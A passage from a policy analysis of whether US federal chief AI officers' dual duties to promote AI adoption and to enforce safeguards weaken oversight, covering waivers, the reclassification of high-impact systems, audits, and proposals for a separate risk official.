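The waiver is puzzling because the department also listed the tool as not high-impact, and the minimum practices don't apply to such tools. The department may have changed the label after granting the waiver, or the laboratory may have filled in the form out of caution. Although an official with a promotion duty did set a safeguard aside, this is weak evidence that the CAIO put adoption first, because searching documents for past lessons is unlikely to threaten anyone's rights.

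Agencies have used reclassification far more often. They determined that 110 systems presumed to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one for every four systems they labelled high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 systems had lost their higher-risk label, including nine that Justice used for law enforcement. Only eight had gained one. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

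Many of these decisions are probably right. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) presumes that whole categories of use are high-impact, so some harmless systems will fall into them. The two systems that the Department of Energy relabelled were Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

Some decisions at the Department of Health and Human Services are harder to assess. The department labelled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact. In 2024 it had listed a tool that sorted reports about the safety of children released from the care of its refugee office and recommended which reports staff should handle first. The department classed that tool as affecting safety. A very similar entry for 2025 doesn't mention priorities, and the department says the tool only extracts facts and checks that forms are complete. If so, the department may be right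 not to label it high-impact. But if the tool still influences which reports staff read first, an error could leave a child in danger. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

Homeland Security gave a similar reason for exempting ELITE, a tool made by Palantir. FedScoop reported that the department described the tool's outputs as "limited to normalized address data". Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, describes an app that ICE agents use to map potential deportation targets in an area. A list of addresses can determine which homes agents visit.

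Agencies often argue that a human makes the final decision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) endorsed a version of this argument in its August 2026 advice on hiring. OPM said that an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning behind the output before adopting it. OPM's chief information officer said the advice was for "overly cautious" agencies (Alder 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). OPM also reminded agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit a tool.

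Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls the human-review defence a fallacy. The defence depends, at least, on officials having time for a real review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes an IT security manager at the Agriculture Department who said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was not talking about hiring or benefits, but an agency too short of staff to check an AI's work can't cite those checks as a reason to skip the minimum practices.

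Reclassification may therefore matter more than waivers. It removes all the safeguards, needs no yearly renewal and does not require the CAIO's decision, whereas a waiver removes only particular safeguards for a year at a time. A CAIO who favours adoption can promote it without granting any waivers, by leaving colleagues' reclassifications alone, and the public record will not show whether the CAIO agreed with them or never reviewed them.

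### Waiving a department's own prohibitions

A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 gives the department's CAIO the much broader power to waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). CDO Magazine reported that the 2025 version banned improper profiling and "unlawful or improper" large-scale surveillance. The new version keeps the surveillance ban almost unchanged but lets the CAIO waive it.

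A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", so the CAIO can't authorise surveillance that breaks a statute or the Constitution. Because OMB's rules are government-wide policy, its conditions for waiving a minimum practice should still apply. The CAIO can waive only the extra protections that the department chose to add. Those protections matter most where the law is unclear, because they may be the only rule there.

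Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the CAIO can lift a prohibition without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notice to Congress or the public, and without an expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center thinks that any competent CAIO could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies. The directive also weakens the role of the chief privacy officer, who is outside the CAIO's office. That officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now has to ensure only that it complies with them.

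Wilkinson quotes no reply from the department about the waiver power. ICE did comment on a $125 million contract, awarded in September, for services that could monitor a million people. The agency said it would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive, but that is little reassurance if the CAIO can waive the relevant part. A waiver that expired after a few weeks would meet a security department's occasional need to act quickly in an emergency, which is the best defence of the power.

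There is no public sign that anyone has used the power. It is also unclear who holds it, because the department has had no publicly known CAIO since August.

The Department of Transportation (2026) also lets its chief data and AI officer waive the department's AI policy, but with more checks. An office that wants a waiver must justify it, say how long it will last and set milestones for complying. Security, privacy and legal officials also review waivers. The AI officer still makes the decision, and must give reasons for refusing a waiver but not for granting one. This makes approval the easier choice for an officer who is also responsible for communicating the value of AI.

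### What auditors found

The Small Business Administration had done little of the required work by September 2026, when its inspector general published an advisory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had not convened its AI governance board, finished its AI strategy or set up a process for identifying high-impact systems. Its inventory also left out a model it was piloting to detect fraud in pandemic loans.

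The inspector general thought the fraud model was high-impact, but managers said it was not, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent". A wrongly flagged small business could face an investigation, so the inspector general has the better argument. The agency accepted all six of the advisory's recommendations, including one to identify high-impact systems better. Bracken does not report that the agency changed the model's label.

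The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Those failures began before any agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, so a dual mandate does not explain much of them. The agency's deputy chief information officer wrote that it was still building the structures it needed to manage AI.

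OMB's guidance also has gaps. It fully addressed only two of ten challenges that experts had identified in protecting privacy when agencies use AI, according to GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026). OMB did not comment on the draft report.

No agency has published a case in which a separate safety team or board stopped or changed an AI system. The General Services Administration has an AI safety team, but its inventory does not sort systems by risk, and the agency told FedScoop in April that it had not had to stop using any system for breaking the rules. The team may have fixed problems early or found none, or it may have had little influence. MedTech Dive reported that the Department of Health and Human Services planned a board of senior leaders to set protocols for high-impact AI. The department has only two such systems, so the board would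 have very little to oversee.

### Would the record differ without a dual mandate?

Agencies left safeguards unfinished and removed labels that would have required them, as one would expect if CAIOs put promotion first. But staff shortages, White House priorities or weak enforcement could each have led to the same results even if the officers' only duty were safety.

A safety official without enough staff would also leave entries blank, and might welcome a downgrade because it means less work. *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health lost more than 4,000 employees in about a year, while its AI uses rose from 82 to 124. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

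White House priorities may explain part of this record, since a separate safety official would have received the same OPM advice and faced the same pressure to adopt AI. The wording of the test also changed between administrations, which could account for some of the 32 downgrades. But the current White House can't be the only cause of the low numbers at Health and Human Services, which labeled only four systems higher-risk in 2024, under President Biden, when it already had more AI uses than any other agency.

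Homeland Security missed the April deadline by more than three months, and FedScoop reported no penalty. FedScoop also reported that OMB had approved five short extensions for the department under the Biden administration's rules, so someone outside the department at least had to agree to the delay. Any official will find it harder to make colleagues meet a deadline if missing it has no consequences.

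OMB gives both duties to every CAIO, so there are no CAIOs without a dual mandate to compare them with. Differences between agencies show that other factors matter a great deal. Veterans Affairs labelled 59 percent of its AI uses high-impact, while Health and Human Services labelled fewer than 1 percent. Both departments answer to the same White House, follow the same OMB rules and have a CAIO with both duties. Their work differs, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, but Brookings also counted 89 health and medical uses of AI at Health and Human Services. A dual mandate could be lowering standards in both departments, but it can't explain the gap between them.

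A more useful comparison would be between agencies where an official with no promotion duty decides whether a system is high-impact and agencies where the CAIO or the office that wants the system decides. The two groups would need similar numbers of staff per system and similar kinds of AI. Both would be under the same White House and OMB, so neither institution could easily explain a difference between the groups.

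Inspectors general could take a random sample of systems and classify them without knowing the agency's label. This would be a better measure than the number of exemptions, because many exemptions are correct. Suppose they checked 50 exempted systems from agencies where the official who promotes AI decides on exemptions, and 50 from agencies where a separate official does. If 15 exemptions were wrong in the first group and 5 in the second, the promotion duty would be a likely cause. If the difference disappeared among agencies with similar staffing, a shortage of staff would be the better explanation. If both groups had 15 wrong, separating the decision would not have helped, and pressure or weak enforcement common to both groups would be more plausible causes.

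Careful agencies may be more likely to appoint a separate reviewer, just as cautious banks may be more likely to hire a powerful risk officer. A better test would follow agencies that changed who decides and compare their errors before and after the change with those of agencies that changed nothing. The new reviewer should come from existing staff, since otherwise any improvement might be due to the added staff. To test enforcement separately, OMB could audit some agencies at random and see whether they granted fewer wrong exemptions afterwards.

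Researchers could not do this well with the current inventories. Some agencies do not label systems by risk, and others do not give them permanent identification numbers, so researchers can lose track of a system when its name changes. Because of Homeland Security's deletions, researchers would also have to save each version of an inventory before the agency replaced it.

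## Which separations help, and how they would apply to a chief AI officer

An agency could separate its chief AI officer's (CAIO's) promotion and safety duties without creating a new regulator. The table compares five arrangements, ordered from easiest to hardest for a promoter to override. A law that puts safety first is not strictly a structural separation, because it leaves both duties with the same people, but Congress has used it in place of one.

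| Arrangement | What the cases showed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A law that puts safety first | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was calling airlines "customers" seven years after Congress made safety its highest priority | Staff may neglect whatever ranks lower |
| A reviewer outside the project | Outside experts doubted the Detroit reactor's safety in 1956, and the Atomic Energy Commission approved it anyway | Some delay; the reviewer relies on the builders for information |
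| A separate safety official under the agency head | The Atomic Energy Commission's regulators, separate from 1961, still needed the developers to pay for safety research | Isolation, because colleagues may bring projects late |
| An outside body that must approve waivers | No case tested this for AI; the Fish and Wildlife Service's similar power over other agencies' projects protects species better than advice does | Delay, litigation and less knowledge of the agency's work |
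| A separate agency | Japan's new nuclear regulator refused to let a reactor restart, but its American counterpart gave way at Davis-Besse | Duplicate staff, poor coordination and lost expertise |

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could rank a CAIO's duties in one sentence, which the CAIO could quote to an impatient agency head. The ranking would not settle how many weeks of testing are enough. Ranking can also lead an official to neglect some duties. Carrigan and Poole describe how the Food and Drug Administration earned a good reputation by concentrating on approving new medicines, while paying less attention to those already on sale. A CAIO might similarly study each new system closely and seldom look at the ones already running.

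OMB already requires agencies to have each high-impact system reviewed by someone who did not help develop it. An agency could strengthen this review by choosing a reviewer from outside the CAIO's office and requiring a written answer to each objection. The reviewer still couldn't stop a system, but if it later failed, investigators would know who had dismissed the reviewer's objections.

Separating staff inside one organisation can also cause resentment. Carrigan and Poole cite a State Department reorganisation in which groups with different professional norms and appraisal systems clashed, partly because some employees thought their role had shrunk. An agency that rewards developers for launching systems and risk staff for finding faults would probably see some of the same conflict.

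### Keeping advocates out of the decision

Some federal agencies investigate a company, bring a case against it and then judge the case. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets basic procedures for federal agencies, limits the unfairness of this by separating the staff who do each job. A federal appeals court held in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* that the rule also covers people whose earlier work on a case gave them a stake in winning it.

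The rule, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, has three main parts:

- An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings.
- The official who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators or prosecutors.
- That official may not privately consult anyone about a disputed fact.

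*Separation of Functions* (1984), an article on energy regulation, describes the aim as protecting the decision-maker's independence by keeping staff with inconsistent functions "such as prosecution, investigation, or advocacy" from advising them. Promoting an AI system is a kind of advocacy. The Energy Department, which both promotes nuclear power and enforces safety rules on its own contractors, uses a similar separation. Under its regulations in the eCFR, once a contractor has asked for a hearing on a nuclear safety violation, the director who prosecutes the case may not privately discuss its merits with the official who will decide it.

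The act does not cover waivers of AI safeguards, because it applies only where a statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. It also exempts agency heads and decisions on initial licences, which resemble waivers more than prosecutions do. OMB could still apply the same principle by barring anyone who proposed, bought or built a system from deciding on its waiver. A small agency could follow this rule, because its CAIO could sponsor one system and decide on the waiver for another. When the CAIO was barred, a colleague or another agency's CAIO could decide.

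A case-by-case rule would address attachment to a particular project, but not a CAIO's general duty to increase adoption. It would also make expert advice harder to get. The people who built a system know the most about it, and if they can speak to the decision-maker only on the record, simple questions will take longer to answer.

### Investigators who do not regulate

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 to investigate transport accidents, and attached it to the Transportation Department, which also contained the FAA. The board often had to examine the FAA's rules and inspections. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the board out of the department. Congress reasoned that investigators may have to criticise a federal agency or its officials, and that only a wholly separate body can do this properly.

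After the 1996 ValuJet crash, the National Transportation Safety Board partly blamed the FAA, which had rejected the board's 1988 advice on fire protection. An FAA investigator would have had to blame a decision by their own agency. The board has no rules of its own to defend and does not have to balance its findings against the cost to airlines.

The same case shows a drawback of this independence. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them, so its 1988 warning did not protect the passengers on Flight 592. The board also lacks some of the knowledge that regulators and manufacturers have, so it lets them help gather facts but not write its analysis. Its members' jobs are also less secure than they once were. President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on commissions makes such dismissals easier to defend.

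An investigator of this kind for federal AI would not need to take any duty away from a CAIO. But AI failures can be harder to notice than plane crashes. A model that wrongly refuses benefits may leave only scattered complaints, so the investigator would have to search for failures, for instance by rechecking a sample of refused claims.

Inspectors general do some of this already. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, notes that they know their agencies well and can see almost any document, but mostly look backward for fraud, waste and abuse. The Small Business Administration's inspector general went further in 2026 by disputing the label on a fraud model. Bagley also considered inspectors general "fiercely independent", but he wrote before Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also investigates agencies, but typically at the request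 of congressional committees, and those committees may be part of the problem. Bagley therefore proposes a new body within the executive branch that would look for undue industry influence across all agencies and report what it finds, but would have no power to act.

### Budgets, appointments and information

In *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow argues that legal protection from dismissal matters less than people think. A president who chooses loyal officials seldom needs to fire them. Barkow is mainly concerned with capture, in which an agency gives too much weight to the industry it regulates. She argues that an agency's funding, appointments and information affect its ability to resist capture at least as much as protection from dismissal does.

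**Budgets.** The Consumer Product Safety Commission is allowed to send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, yet its budget went decades without a significant increase after inflation. Charging fees to industry is an alternative, but it can backfire when companies can choose their regulator. Banks had that choice, and Barkow recounts that two federal regulators competed for their fees by overriding state consumer-protection laws.

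**Appointments.** Congress can require particular expertise, which narrows the president's choice, or restrict the jobs officials may take afterwards. Carrigan and Poole use the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to show how much one appointment can change. The commission's lawsuits fell almost at once after President Reagan named a pro-industry general counsel in 1981, and rose just as quickly when he left.

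**Information.** An agency with few powerful allies can win public support by publishing facts that voters care about. Barkow suggests giving such agencies their own research staff and letting them testify to Congress without OMB's prior approval.

An agency could appoint a separate risk official and still get the post's budget, expertise or type of appointment wrong. If the chief information officer sets the risk official's budget, that officer can underfund the tests most likely to stop a launch, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's developers underfunded cooling research. OMB requires a CAIO to have significant expertise in AI, but an expert in building systems may know little about testing them for harm. A career civil servant might suit the risk post better than a political appointee. Carrigan and Poole report that agencies led by career officials scored better on OMB's old programme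 ratings, though such officials also follow elected leaders less closely.

Barkow also warns that insulating a body achieves little if a political body can veto its decisions. This is a serious problem for any plan to send waivers to OMB for approval. OMB is outside the agency, so it has no backlog to clear, but it is part of the White House and wrote the policy directing agencies to adopt AI faster.

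### Applying the EU test to the CAIO

European law bars a data protection officer from deciding why and how an organisation uses the data that the officer monitors. The table applies the same test to a CAIO, who must oversee compliance with the AI safeguards.

| The CAIO's other task | Would it conflict with overseeing safeguards? |
|---|---|
| Keeping the inventory or advising on staff training | Probably not |
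| Urging colleagues to adopt AI | Unclear, because encouraging a use is not deciding on it |
| Choosing or building systems as chief information officer | Yes |
| Certifying a pilot or waiving a safeguard | Arguably, because the CAIO would monitor a system after lifting its protections |

The last row applies even to an officer with no promotion duty. If that officer both grants waivers and checks compliance, they have a reason not to find faults that a waived safeguard would have caught. A court might instead treat granting waivers as part of supervision, because a waiver doesn't decide what the system is for. The EU test was also written for advisers, who do not approve anything, and every official with approval power acquires some stake in past approvals.

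One official could grant waivers while another audited the systems. That would remove the doubt, but a small agency may struggle to find even one person qualified for either job. The agency's inspector general could do the audits instead.

### One waiver request under three arrangements

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 benefit applications a month and has bought a model to screen them. The model recommends which applications to reject, and busy staff usually follow its recommendations. Using the model would cut the average wait by 20 days. An independent review would take six weeks, and about 28,000 applicants would miss the faster service during that time. The programme office asks for a waiver of the review.

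Each month, the model also wrongly rejects 200 eligible applicants with irregular work histories. Nobody has noticed, because the office tested it only on typical applicants. A waiver needs renewing after a year, and by then the model could have wrongly rejected 2,400 people. Appeals or monitoring might reveal the errors sooner, since the waiver would not remove those safeguards.

Under the present rules, the model is presumed high-impact because it screens benefit claims, so the office's request goes to the CAIO. The office's best argument is that the review would be an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. A six-week wait only weakly supports that, especially if the review could run alongside other preparations. A careful CAIO would refuse, but one who had promised the agency head a working model by the end of the quarter might decide that the backlog makes the delay unacceptable.

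None of the officials the CAIO consults can veto the waiver. OMB may hear of it only after the model has started rejecting people, and the memo sets no date for the public summary. The CAIO does not have to report a refusal to anyone outside the agency, so a CAIO who rightly refuses a waiver gets no public credit.

**A separate risk official** applies the same legal test but has no adoption target to meet, and so has more reason to ask which applicants the office left out of its tests. That question might expose the fault. A good outcome would be a shorter review that concentrated on unusual work histories.

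The programme office could then appeal to the agency head, who wants the backlog gone. If the head can quietly overrule the risk official, the result may be the same as under the present rules. Requiring the head to sign a public explanation would make overruling riskier for the head. The new post would also make no difference if the official had too few staff to examine the tests.

**Outside approval and publication.** Here the agency must publish its request and get an outside body's consent before using the model without a review. Claimants' lawyers could point out that people with irregular work often have unusual records, and the outside body could demand a test. This arrangement is the most likely to reveal the fault before the model harms anyone, provided the public summary shows which applicants the office tested the model on.

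It could also be slow. White House reviews of nuclear rules recently averaged 70 days. If waiver approvals took as long, they would take longer than the six-week review that the office wanted to skip. That would end waivers sought only to save time, but it would also block an agency with a real emergency. A temporary waiver that expired after 30 days unless the outside body renewed it would deal with most emergencies.

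The programme office could also avoid the review by having the model reclassified as not high-impact, or by asking the CAIO to certify the launch as a small pilot. Agencies have used reclassification far more often than waivers, so a rule that covered only waivers would miss most of the decisions that matter. Outside approval would have to cover reclassifications and pilots too, or at least a random sample of them.

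### Proposals for changing the post

One 2023 bill would have strengthened the CAIO and another would have added a separate check, but neither became law. Senator Gary Peters' AI LEAD Act would have written the CAIO post into law without creating a separate official for risk. Senator Edward Markey's Eliminating BIAS Act would have required every agency that uses, funds or oversees AI to have a civil rights office with experts on algorithmic harm. That office would have looked for evidence against a system without also having to promote it, but only evidence of bias and similar harms.

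Auditors, including GAO and the Small Business Administration's inspector general, have mostly asked agencies to follow the existing rules. Their recommendations would produce better evidence about CAIOs' decisions but leave those decisions with the same officers.

Langevin puts more weight on staff and money than on the design of the post. She notes that OMB sets no minimum resources for a CAIO, that 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025, and that the administration cut some digital teams entirely. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small criminal justice body, was still developing its waiver policy when she reviewed its plans. Langevin also cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies. Most agencies did not yet have to appoint a CAIO, so a dual mandate cannot explain those failures.

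None of these proposals would take the promotion duty away from CAIOs. Bagley gives a reason to expect few proposals that would. Voters seldom notice how an agency is organised, so legislators gain little by reforming it. A CAIO's duties are easier to change than an agency's because OMB sets them by memorandum, but a later administration could reverse the change just as easily.

### Whether colleagues would listen to a risk official

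A separate risk official might find the right problems and still be ignored, because colleagues who get no help from that official have little reason to consult them early. On this view, an official with both duties does more for safety through influence than a separate risk official would through formal objections.

Past cases partly support this argument. The Atomic Energy Commission overrode its outside experts on the Detroit reactor and two of its own staff on emergency cooling. But those people could only advise. When Japan's new regulator refused to let the Tsuruga reactor restart, the owner could not simply go ahead. These cases suggest that a risk official needs the power to withhold approval more than they need a promotion duty.

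A programme office that consults a CAIO early may still not follow the CAIO's advice. It may welcome help with a contract but resist a request for three more months of testing. The CAIO then has to choose between insisting on the testing and keeping the goodwill that brings in the next project, whereas a risk official has less goodwill to lose.

An agency could give its risk official early access to a project by withholding the project's money until the official has seen the plan. The agency should then record how many plans arrived before the contract was signed and how often managers accepted the official's conditions. If most plans arrived late or managers rejected nearly every condition, the critics would be right about that agency.

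The rule could create a bottleneck if one official with two assistants had to approve every system, and managers would have a good excuse to go around them. An agency could start by applying the rule to waivers, pilots and exemptions from the high-impact category, and leave ordinary systems to the existing reviewers. The 2025 inventories listed only 110 such exemptions across the government, so most agencies would need very few extra staff to check theirs.
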